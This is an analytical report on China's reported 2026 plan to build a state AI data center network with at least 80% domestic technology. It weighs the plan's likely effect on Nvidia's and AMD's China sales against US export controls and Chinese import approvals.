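# What China's 2026 plan for AI data centers built on domestic chips means for Nvidia and AMD

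## Nvidia's and AMD's business in China before June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, which, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), would effectively squeeze out the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD. China's AI server market was worth $16 billion in the first half of 2025, and Nvidia held about 62% of it, according to IDC estimates published by the World Internet Conference (2026). Most of Nvidia's share of this business was gone before the Bloomberg report, for reasons that predate the plan.

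### What the chips do, and why buyers want Nvidia's

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations behind AI models. These are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. Most of the calculations don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do many at once, far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games. Customers use them for training, in which a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, in which the finished model handles users' requests.

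Buyers of AI chips pay for fast memory and fast links between chips as well as calculating speed. The processor has to fetch a model's numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked close to the processor. Inference depends especially on this memory, because a language model's numbers pass through the processor again and again as the model produces text. Link speed matters because large models need many chips at once. US officials have at different times written calculating speed, link speed and memory bandwidth into their export rules, and Nvidia has redesigned its products for China around each version.

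Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs using CUDA, a software platform the company introduced in 2006. More than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and Nvidia's other tools, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt and retune its programs, and it may need months of engineering before the new hardware runs well.

How much CUDA still protects Nvidia in China is disputed. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites the Chinese business magazine Caijing's view that domestic AI chips were usable but still some way from being good to use. It also quotes an expert who expected CUDA's advantage to shrink, because it mattered most when developers worked with many different kinds of models, and they have since converged on a few large ones and a few common programming frameworks. That argument is plausible,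 but Nvidia's products were still popular in the summer of 2026, according to a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies reported by Fortune (2026). Those who ran the survey nonetheless expected Nvidia's share to fall. The sample was small and did not cover the internet companies that buy the most chips.

### Who buys AI chips in China

Caijing, as summarized by ChinaTalk, divides the builders of Chinese AI data centers into private internet companies, state-owned telecom carriers, and a third group of local governments and other state-owned firms. For 2024, it projected capital spending of more than 130 billion yuan by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. China Mobile and China Telecom, the two carriers that disclosed plans, intended to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing. Local governments and state firms launched projects worth at least 27.5 billion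 yuan between January and mid-October. These sums are not directly comparable. The internet companies' total covers everything they build or lease, but excludes TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which publishes no such accounts. The count for local governments is very incomplete.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent favored Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025), while the carriers bought foreign chips only occasionally, to satisfy particular customers. In two tenders, China Mobile, one of the carriers, sought more than 9,200 servers built around Ascend, the AI chip line of the Chinese company Huawei. At four to eight chips per server, that is between 36,000 and 74,000 chips. The carriers' customers help explain this choice. Their cloud services mainly serve government bodies and state-owned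 enterprises, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China.

Caijing estimated that buyers in China added 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated more than a million H20s and 550,000 Huawei chips, but most of the Chinese industry insiders Caijing consulted did not find those numbers credible. In both estimates, Nvidia's share of the total is roughly two thirds or a little more. IDC's figures for early 2025 put Chinese makers at about 35% of the server market and Nvidia at 62%, leaving about 3% for AMD and all other foreign suppliers.

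China Mobile and China Telecom, which would operate most of the new network under the draft plan, were already the customers least likely to order from Nvidia.

### US controls and the chips designed around them

In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

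The 2022 rule set limits on a chip's calculating performance and the speed of its link to other chips, but a chip that stayed under the link limit of 600 gigabytes per second needed no licence, however fast it calculated. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept the processors of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* gives a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second for both chips, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300 for the H800. At either speed the H800 was still very capable, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its language model.

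US officials concluded that such chips offered nearly the same training capability as the ones they had restricted. On 17 October 2023 they dropped the link test and put a new one in its place, which Georgetown University's CSET sets out in detail. It relies on two numbers. Total processing performance is a score for how many operations a chip can perform per second. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, and it serves as a rough measure of how modern the chip is. A data center chip needs a full licence if

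- its total performance is 4,800 or more, or
- its total performance is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more.

The second condition keeps buyers from making up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. A chip that scores 1,600 on 250 square millimeters has a density of 6.4 per square millimeter and needs a licence, while an older design that spreads the same performance over 800 square millimeters has a density of 2 and needs none. Chips between the two can fall into a middle category with a faster licence procedure.

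The new test covered the A800 and H800. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay just within the limit and it still enabled AI work, she would "control it the very next day."

Nvidia redesigned its chips anyway, and in November 2023 it announced the H20 and two lesser chips, the L20 and L2. The H20 is an H100 with fewer computing cores, which lowers its score in the 2023 test. That test did not measure memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of it. The chip was therefore much weaker than Nvidia's best products for training but well suited to inference. Biden administration officials considered restricting the H20 but did not. They had an estimate that running advanced models would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much without it, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). AMD also designed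 its counterpart, the MI308, to fit the American limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU*.

Nvidia could sell the H20 freely for about a year and a half. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors, reports that the same requirement applied to the MI308 and warns of charges of up to about $800 million. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

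Four months later the US government changed course. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, both companies agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales, and in August 2025 it issued the first licences for the H20 and MI308. The agreement had a weak legal basis. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a separate statute forbids fees for export licences, and Nvidia says the government never published a regulation to put the 15% share into law.

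Administration officials who supported the reversal argued that China's AI developers should stay dependent on second-rate American chips for as long as possible, since every H20 sale deprived Huawei of revenue and of experience with customers. Opponents replied that the chips would add to China's computing power. Both sides assumed that Chinese companies would be able to buy them.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, in return for a 25% payment. The "same approach" would apply to AMD, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). US officials had reviewed applications for chips of that class under a presumption of denial until new rules changed this in January 2026.

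### Two permissions and a buyer free to choose

To sell an AI chip to a Chinese data center, Nvidia or AMD needs an export licence from the US government and permission from the Chinese government to bring the chip into the country, which this report calls import approval. The buyer must also be free to choose a foreign chip.

Nvidia's H20 lacked a US licence between April and August 2025. Around the time the licences were granted, Chinese authorities were sending notices discouraging a range of companies from using the chip. A Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives, which drew on more than half a dozen people familiar with the policy discussions, describes the notices as guidance, not an outright ban. They most strongly discouraged using the H20 for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In some notices, the authorities asked companies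 why they had bought the H20 instead of a local chip, whether they needed it, and whether they had found security problems in it. One of Bloomberg's sources said the pressure extended to AMD's accelerators, though it was unclear whether any notice named the MI308.

By this account, Chinese officials had two motives. They worried that someone abroad might be able to track Nvidia's chips or shut them down remotely, which Nvidia vehemently denied. They also wanted companies to shift their orders to Chinese chipmakers, though MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* observed that domestic chips were then worse and scarcer than Western ones. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought the authorities were using uncertainty to reserve enough demand for Huawei to sell the chips it made, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs.

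Chinese internet companies had bought hundreds of thousands of H20s a year before the US licensed sales of the chip in August 2025. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under those licences, against $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the licence requirement arrived. In November 2025 the company described its data center chip sales to China as essentially nil, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune in *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending*. The notices probably do not explain the whole drop, because the US licences covered only certain H20 products and certain customers.

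In late 2025, the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H20 in China was that buyers were not free to choose it. Operators of state-funded data centers had even less freedom. By November, Chinese authorities had reportedly barred foreign accelerators from such projects still under construction, according to TechRadar's *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*. The H200 was later held up by import controls. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

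In early 2026, Nvidia told investors that it could not deliver a competitive data center product for China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. Its February forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data center chips in China. The draft plan would take the choice of chip away from the operators of the state network. Nvidia and AMD could lose only sales that both governments would otherwise have allowed, and there were very few of those in June 2026.

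## What the draft plan says and how much spending it covers

All public information about the draft plan's terms comes from one news article, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that discussions were at an early stage and that details could change. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency drafting the plan, did not reply to Bloomberg's request for comment. Neither did the finance ministry, which issues China's government bonds, or the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom.

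Other outlets then repeated the story. Reuters' *China prepares $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* credited Bloomberg, as did The Next Web the same day, and TechRadar followed on 17 June. Together, these articles count as one piece of evidence. Some used stronger words than Bloomberg, which wrote of "effectively squeezing out" Nvidia and AMD. The Next Web wrote in its headline that China planned to "lock Nvidia out", and TechRadar, in one version of its headline, described the network as "all powered by domestically made silicon", although the reported minimum was 80%. Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) described China as "committing" the money, but Bloomberg reported that officials were still drafting the plan.

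### The reported terms

The draft plan would connect China's scattered data centers into one network by 2028. Several of Bloomberg's sources described the 80% requirement and the funding, but only one named China Mobile and China Telecom as the main operators. Most of the 2 trillion yuan would come from state funds that invest in strategic industries and from government debt, including ultra-long-term special bonds, which usually run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would make up the rest.

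In a computing network, the calculations happen on chips at a fixed site, and only the job and its result travel, unlike in a power grid, which carries the electricity itself, as 网易's *10万亿级大棋局* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article on the Chinese portal NetEase, explains. A national node in Zhengzhou already takes in data from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, processes it on tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators and sends back the results, according to 新华社's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a feature by the state news agency Xinhua. The node belongs to a national system that can assign work to sites with different kinds of chips, so such a network could in principle combine Huawei sites with Nvidia sites.

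Parts of the plan were public before June. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) says that the NDRC and two other agencies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025, and that officials at the time projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. Bloomberg had described the plan's investment goal as previously unreported. The matching sums suggest that Trivium is right about where the number came from. But the 2025 figure was a forecast of total investment, while Bloomberg's sources described a plan that the state would mostly pay for, with a minimum share for Chinese suppliers. Trivium does not trace the state funding or the minimum share to the 2025 guidelines.

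The 2028 date also appears in an earlier government action plan on linking computing facilities, *算力互联互通行动计划*, which set that year for connecting most of the country's public computing capacity to common standards.

One of Bloomberg's sources described the data center plan as part of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that Chinese leaders adopted in April 2026. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) lists the six networks as computing, water, power grids, telecommunications, underground urban pipelines and logistics.

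Bloomberg's sources also said that integrating the power grid could bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. That is hard to reconcile with what the NDRC had said publicly. On 22 May its spokesperson Li Chao said investment in the new power grid alone would exceed 5 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xu's *NDRC* (2026), a People's Daily report. With the data centers added, the total would be more than 7 trillion. A brokerage economist estimates more than 11 trillion yuan for computing, power and telecommunications together, according to 신화망's *中 '육장망(六張網)' 건설 본격화...관련 기업 수주·투자 활발* (2026), from Xinhua's Korean service. Bloomberg's sources were probably counting only part of the grid programme. The difference hardly matters to Nvidia and AMD, because the extra money would mostly buy power lines and storage.

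The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent's was 52.8 billion, mainly for AI infrastructure, according to 网易 (NetEase). At that pace the two companies would spend about 480 billion yuan a year, while the draft plan averages 400 billion a year for the whole state network. The plan would therefore cover less than half of combined state and private spending, even without counting ByteDance and other private buyers.

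At the exchange rate Bloomberg used, 400 billion yuan is about $59 billion. That is roughly a twelfth of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says Meta, Microsoft and other US leaders are setting aside for AI in 2026 alone. Data centers cost less to build in China, so the gap in what the money buys is somewhat narrower.

### What foreign chipmakers could still sell

Bloomberg described the 80% requirement in a single sentence, according to which Huawei and other local suppliers would provide at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips". The Next Web wrote "core technology, AI chips included", and Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* used "underlying technology". Trivium China and the headline of The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* both referred to 80% domestic chips. These wordings describe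 different rules, which would leave different amounts for foreign companies.

In the simplest reading, the operators have to spend at least 80% of their AI chip budget on Chinese chips. The most that all foreign chipmakers together could then sell is

annual spending × share spent on AI chips × 20%.

Bloomberg's sources gave no breakdown of the 2 trillion yuan, so the share spent on chips is an assumption. Cheap construction and labor in China would raise that share, while the plan's spending on faster communications links would lower it. At $59 billion of spending a year, the results are as follows.

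| Share of spending that goes to AI chips | Chip spending per year | Open to all foreign chipmakers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $17.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 40% | $23.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 50% | $29.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 60% | $35.4 billion | $7.1 billion |

I would not read these as forecasts.

These figures are yearly averages, and actual spending would rise and fall with construction. The middle case of $29.5 billion a year for chips is close to the size of the entire Chinese AI server market in early 2025, which was about $32 billion on an annualized basis.

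In the middle case, foreign chipmakers would share at most $5.9 billion a year, or about four months of Nvidia's H20 sales at their early-2025 rate of $4.6 billion a quarter. If they split that amount as they split the server market in early 2025, Nvidia would get about $5.6 billion, and AMD and the others together about $0.3 billion.

The result changes considerably depending on whether officials measure the 80% by money, number of chips or computing power, which is the measure the Chinese government uses to report national capacity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator buys 10,000 chips, and that a foreign chip costs twice as much as a Chinese one and does three times the work.

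| 80% measured by | Most foreign chips among 10,000 | Foreign share of chip spending | Per year, if chips cost $29.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,000 | 33% | $9.8 billion |
| Money | 1,111 | 20% | $5.9 billion |
| Computing power | 769 | 14% | $4.2 billion |

A count of chips favors Nvidia because its products are expensive, and a count of computing power works against it because they are fast.

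The result also depends on what counts as technology. If the 80% applies to all the equipment in the network, operators could buy the servers, cables and cooling from Chinese companies and spend the whole 20% foreign allowance on chips. If all $59 billion a year counted as technology, that allowance would be $11.8 billion, or 40% of the chip budget in the middle case. The real figure would be lower, because some of the money has to pay for land and buildings, and other foreign parts might use up some of the allowance.

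Bloomberg refers to local suppliers, not locally made chips. Read literally, that includes a Chinese company that builds Nvidia chips into its servers. Officials who want to replace US technology would be very unlikely to accept that, but they would need a written rule to exclude such a company. They would also have to decide whether a Huawei accelerator with foreign memory counts as fully Chinese.

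The plan's effect on Nvidia also depends on whether the 80% applies to each data center or only to the network as a whole. If it applies to each data center, an operator could fill up to a fifth of every site with foreign chips. Mixing chips this way would be awkward, because large training jobs run best on many identical chips with fast links between them, and the operator would need separate versions of its CUDA programs for the Chinese chips. If the 80% applies only to the whole network, one site in five could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Spending on foreign chips would be the same in both cases, but Nvidia's products would be much more useful to operators if they could be grouped at dedicated sites.

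The plan would hurt Nvidia most if its requirement for 80% Chinese technology also applied to private data centers that connect to the network. It would then cover the internet companies that used to buy most of Nvidia's chips for China. The government's monitoring and scheduling platform already covers about 70% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to Xinhua. Bloomberg said the broad goal is to connect scattered facilities, but it was unclear how the state network would work alongside those of companies like Alibaba. Nothing in its report suggests that officials intend to extend the requirement to private data centers, and the exclusion of private spending from the 2 trillion yuan suggests that they don't.

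### Whether this amounts to a lockout

"Lock out" is too strong a description of the reported terms alone. A fifth of the network's technology could be foreign, and the plan would not stop private companies from choosing their own chips. But foreign chipmakers may still be locked out of the state network. The 80% is a minimum, so operators could comply by buying only Chinese chips, and no reported term reserves the other 20% for foreign companies. If the reported 2025 ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded data centers applies to the new network, foreign chipmakers could not sell to it at all, even if the draft plan allows it.

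Nvidia and AMD would lose far less from the plan than a calculation based on overall market share would show, because China Mobile and China Telecom rarely bought foreign chips. If the two companies bought like average customers, foreign suppliers would get $19.2 billion of the $29.5 billion in yearly chip spending, based on their early-2025 market share of about 65%. A 20% limit would cut that to $5.9 billion, a loss of $13.3 billion. But if the two companies would have spent only 10% of their chip budget on foreign products without the plan, the limit would cost Nvidia and AMD nothing.

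### The plan's status since June

Nine days after Bloomberg's article, Li Chao of the NDRC told a press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the agency would coordinate and provide policy guidance. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports these remarks but does not mention special bonds or a minimum share for Chinese suppliers.

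On 31 July the agency's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said China's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the number to estimates by "relevant institutions", so it is a forecast rather than a budget.

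The 4 trillion yuan includes investment by private companies, which Bloomberg's 2 trillion excludes, so the larger figure doesn't mean the government doubled the draft plan. The two accounts of the funding are harder to reconcile, since Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from government debt and state funds. They can both be true if the draft plan makes up about half of the 4 trillion, because state-owned carriers also count as enterprises and some of the draft plan's money would come from banks and private investors.

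The NDRC said that day that it was still drawing up a special plan or implementation plan for each of the six networks, Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported. In May, Li Chao had promised that the agency would issue such plans quickly.

China's cabinet, the State Council, discussed the computing network on 11 September. It called for better computing facilities, more development and use of key technologies and equipment, and a bigger role for market mechanisms. The official summary in 新华社's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用* doesn't mention a spending figure, bond funding or a minimum share for Chinese chips. An economist quoted by the state broadcaster CCTV in 央视新闻's *国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？* (2026) still expected companies that adapt products to domestic chips to benefit.

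Two broader plans followed in the autumn, both calling for faster construction of the computing network. The Communist Party's cybersecurity commission issued a national plan for information technology up to 2030 on 23 October, and the National Data Administration announced an action plan for the digital economy on 24 November. Summaries by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *国家信息化“十五五”规划：加快构建全国一体化算力网，推动算力、电力、网络协同发展* (2026) and *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026), include no spending total and no 80% requirement.

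No public record from July to late November 2026 shows that the government issued the draft plan, changed its terms or sold special bonds to pay for it, but that does not prove officials dropped it. They could also impose a minimum share for Chinese chips through notices to companies, the method they used against the H20.

The carriers are also expanding with their own money. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. On 6 November it announced plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027, about a quarter of the draft plan's yearly average. Bank of China, working with the three big carriers and an insurer, has promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan in financing by 2030.

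China Mobile is also buying Chinese hardware without waiting for a published 80% requirement. All five bidders in its largest tender so far for AI supernodes offered equipment built around Chinese chips, according to 网易 (NetEase). Supernodes link many accelerators so closely that they work almost as one machine.

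## Chinese purchasing rules and import approvals for foreign AI chips

Chinese officials were telling data center operators to buy domestic chips long before Bloomberg reported on the draft plan. They also use import approvals to control how many Nvidia chips enter the mainland. Most of these measures became known only through reporters' unnamed sources, so it is often unclear who issued them and how widely they apply.

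### The 50% requirement

PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than...* cites an August 2025 South China Morning Post report that data centers across China had to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The requirement began as a local target in Shanghai. In March 2024 the city's communications administration and 11 other departments issued a plan for new AI computing centers to use more than 50% domestic computing chips by 2025, the metals news service SMM (2024) reported. It also set a target of more than 50% for domestic storage.

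The evidence for a national rule is much weaker. It comes from one data center industry adviser, who told the newspaper that the Shanghai quota had become mandatory nationwide. Accounts of the newspaper's report differ on who must follow the rule. PC Gamer refers to data center operators in general, while OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers* applies the 50% to publicly owned ones. If OODA Loop is right, the rule would not apply to Alibaba or ByteDance, and Nvidia would have lost few sales because the state carriers rarely bought foreign chips. By June 2026, Tom's Hardware was listing the requirement as an established national measure.

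A 50% quota for Chinese chips may leave foreign chips with less than half of a data center. Huawei's chips run on its own CANN software rather than CUDA, and the newspaper found that data centers were struggling to combine the two. An operator required to use Chinese chips for half a site can avoid this problem by using them for the whole site.

Shanghai has since raised its target. In March 2025 the city's economy and informatization commission called for 200 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2027 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). More than 70% of it should be "independent and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials use for technology that foreigners can't cut off. That leaves less than 60 exaflops for other technology. The 2024 target was a share of chips, but the new one is a share of computing power, which is the measure that restricts Nvidia most.

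Other Chinese cities were targeting 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips, according to an August 2025 Nikkei Asia headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2025). The draft plan's 80% would be a further increase.

### The ban in state-funded data centers

In November 2025, Reuters reported a much stricter measure. Chinese authorities had issued guidance that new data center projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed people cited in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

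The guidance covered Nvidia's H20 and H200 and its newer, more powerful B200. Of the three, the US allowed Nvidia to sell only the H20 to China at the time, though gray-market dealers widely offered the other two. AMD and Intel also sell data center chips in China, and a ban on foreign AI chips would apply to their accelerators too.

Whether this ban applies to a project depends on where the project's money comes from. A private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips at a site in a northwestern province but put the project on hold before breaking ground. Most Chinese data centers have received some state help with construction, according to Reuters, so the ban could affect many private companies, though the number of projects it covers is unknown.

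The two sources did not identify the agency that issued the order. They said it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Neither the NDRC nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, responded to questions.

The Chinese government issued the orders during a pause in its trade conflict with the US. Days before the report appeared, President Trump had said that the US would let China deal with Nvidia, though not for its most advanced chips. China was closing part of its market just as the US seemed ready to let Nvidia sell more. That timing makes the ban look more like lasting industrial policy than retaliation, but the motive remains uncertain because the evidence is two people's account of an unpublished order.

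### Pressure and rewards for private companies

Chinese officials mostly used persuasion with private companies that spent their own money, as with the H20 notices in the summer of 2025. They may have issued those notices partly because they were offended, as well as for reasons of security and industrial policy. In a headline of 21 August 2025, also in the Hoover Institution list, the Financial Times attributed China's turn against the H20 to "insulting" remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

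The government also offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that bought chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such subsidies would lower the cost of running systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which can rival Nvidia's systems but needs five times as many chips and uses significantly more electricity.

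In May 2026, nine Chinese AI chips, including designs by Huawei, Alibaba, Biren Technology and Moore Threads, passed a government security review. The review gives cautious buyers products they can order without having to defend the choice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy them and doesn't directly reduce Nvidia's or AMD's sales. Officials could also make the review a condition for supplying state projects, which would let them exclude foreign chips without setting a required percentage of domestic ones.

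Private companies still wanted Nvidia's products. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia would have earned in a year from the H20 at its early-2025 rate. Orders of this size suggest that the companies were not under an outright ban. But they may not all be filled, since H200 deliveries fell far short of orders.

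### How officials rationed the H200

Chinese companies need the NDRC's approval for each H200 purchase, even if the US has already licensed the sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The NDRC, which is drafting the 80% requirement, therefore also controls the supply of Nvidia's best licensed chip.

Chinese policy on Nvidia's H200 changed several times during 2026. In January customs officers blocked the chip, although Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. About two weeks later the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and other companies queued, according to a Reuters report in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports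 as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

These approvals were conditional, and no chips had shipped by May. The three companies could not have bought the full amount because US licences capped each buyer at 75,000 chips, or 225,000 for all three. The Financial Times later put the cap at 100,000 each, which would still allow only 300,000. Lutnick blamed the Chinese government for the lack of sales and said it wanted companies to "keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry." As a US official, he had an interest in blaming China, but what the Chinese government did next fits his explanation.

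In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, the technology publication The Information reported. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, or running finished models. This split matches what the chips can do. Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, drawing on the Financial Times).

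The first sizable deliveries came in August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. That was only about 13% of what each could buy, even under the lower US cap. Officials wanted the companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland.

Companies could instead put the chips in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. The Next Web explains that mainland engineers can use computers in Hong Kong remotely. The city also handled more than half of China's chip imports between January and May 2026, worth about $124 billion.

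Hong Kong doesn't have enough data center space for large numbers of H200s, and there are concerns about its power supply, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) article *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. If the city had unlimited room, the Chinese government could reserve mainland data centers for domestic chips at little cost to Nvidia, because Nvidia would earn as much from a chip installed in Hong Kong as from one installed in Beijing.

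### The Hong Kong stockpile

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two unnamed people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). The government had let some chips in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to one person, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

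Reuters did not report who owned the stored chips or how its sources counted them. The best evidence on ownership is the Financial Times report from August, which put Nvidia's own stock at about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. That figure also came from unnamed sources, and summaries of the report do not place the chips in Hong Kong. But the two numbers are close, so they may cover largely the same chips.

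Nvidia's revenue supports the same conclusion. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $27,000 per chip, which makes 600,000 chips worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 89,000 chips at that price, and earlier sales were tiny. Chinese customers had therefore probably paid for fewer than 100,000 H200s, including those already on the mainland, and most of the stockpile probably still belonged to Nvidia.

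Some of the stored chips may have belonged to distributors, which could complicate this estimate. The US had also approved Lenovo, Foxconn and a few others to handle H200 sales. Nvidia would have recorded revenue from selling chips to these companies, though possibly not as sales to China.

The count of 600,000 is plausible but unconfirmed. Ten approved buyers with a cap of 75,000 each could purchase 750,000 chips, so the stockpile would fit within the US licences. But Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. If both the count and Kessler's statement are right, nearly all of the 600,000 arrived in less than four months. Nvidia could have done that by shipping chips it had already made.

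The figure of 10,000 chips per company has somewhat better support. Reuters attributed it to one person, but the Financial Times had already reported the same number for ByteDance and Tencent, citing two people.

Mainland prices show how much the import controls mattered. By the end of October, sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) cites a university procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is roughly $65,000 per card, more than twice the $27,000 price. A lack of production can't explain such prices when hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting across the border.

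Prior reports that Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, concludes that China is "confident in its ability to replace US chips over the medium term". The small approvals in August suggest this confidence had limits, since officials made an exception for the developers that most needed Nvidia's chips. But they kept the exception small even as prices tripled, and less than two weeks after the stockpile became public, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

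### What the 80% requirement adds

If the November 2025 ban applies nationwide and is still in force, new state-funded data centers must already use only Chinese AI chips, so a rule requiring at least 80% seems weaker than the ban. Most coverage in June 2026 presented the 80% requirement as a new barrier to Nvidia and AMD without addressing this discrepancy. The requirement can be read in three ways.

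| Reading of the 80% | Foreign AI chips in the state network | Other foreign equipment |
|---|---|---|
| It restates the ban | None | No new limit |
| It extends the ban to other equipment | None | Limited to the 20% allowance |
| It loosens the ban | Up to 20% | Depends on what counts as technology |

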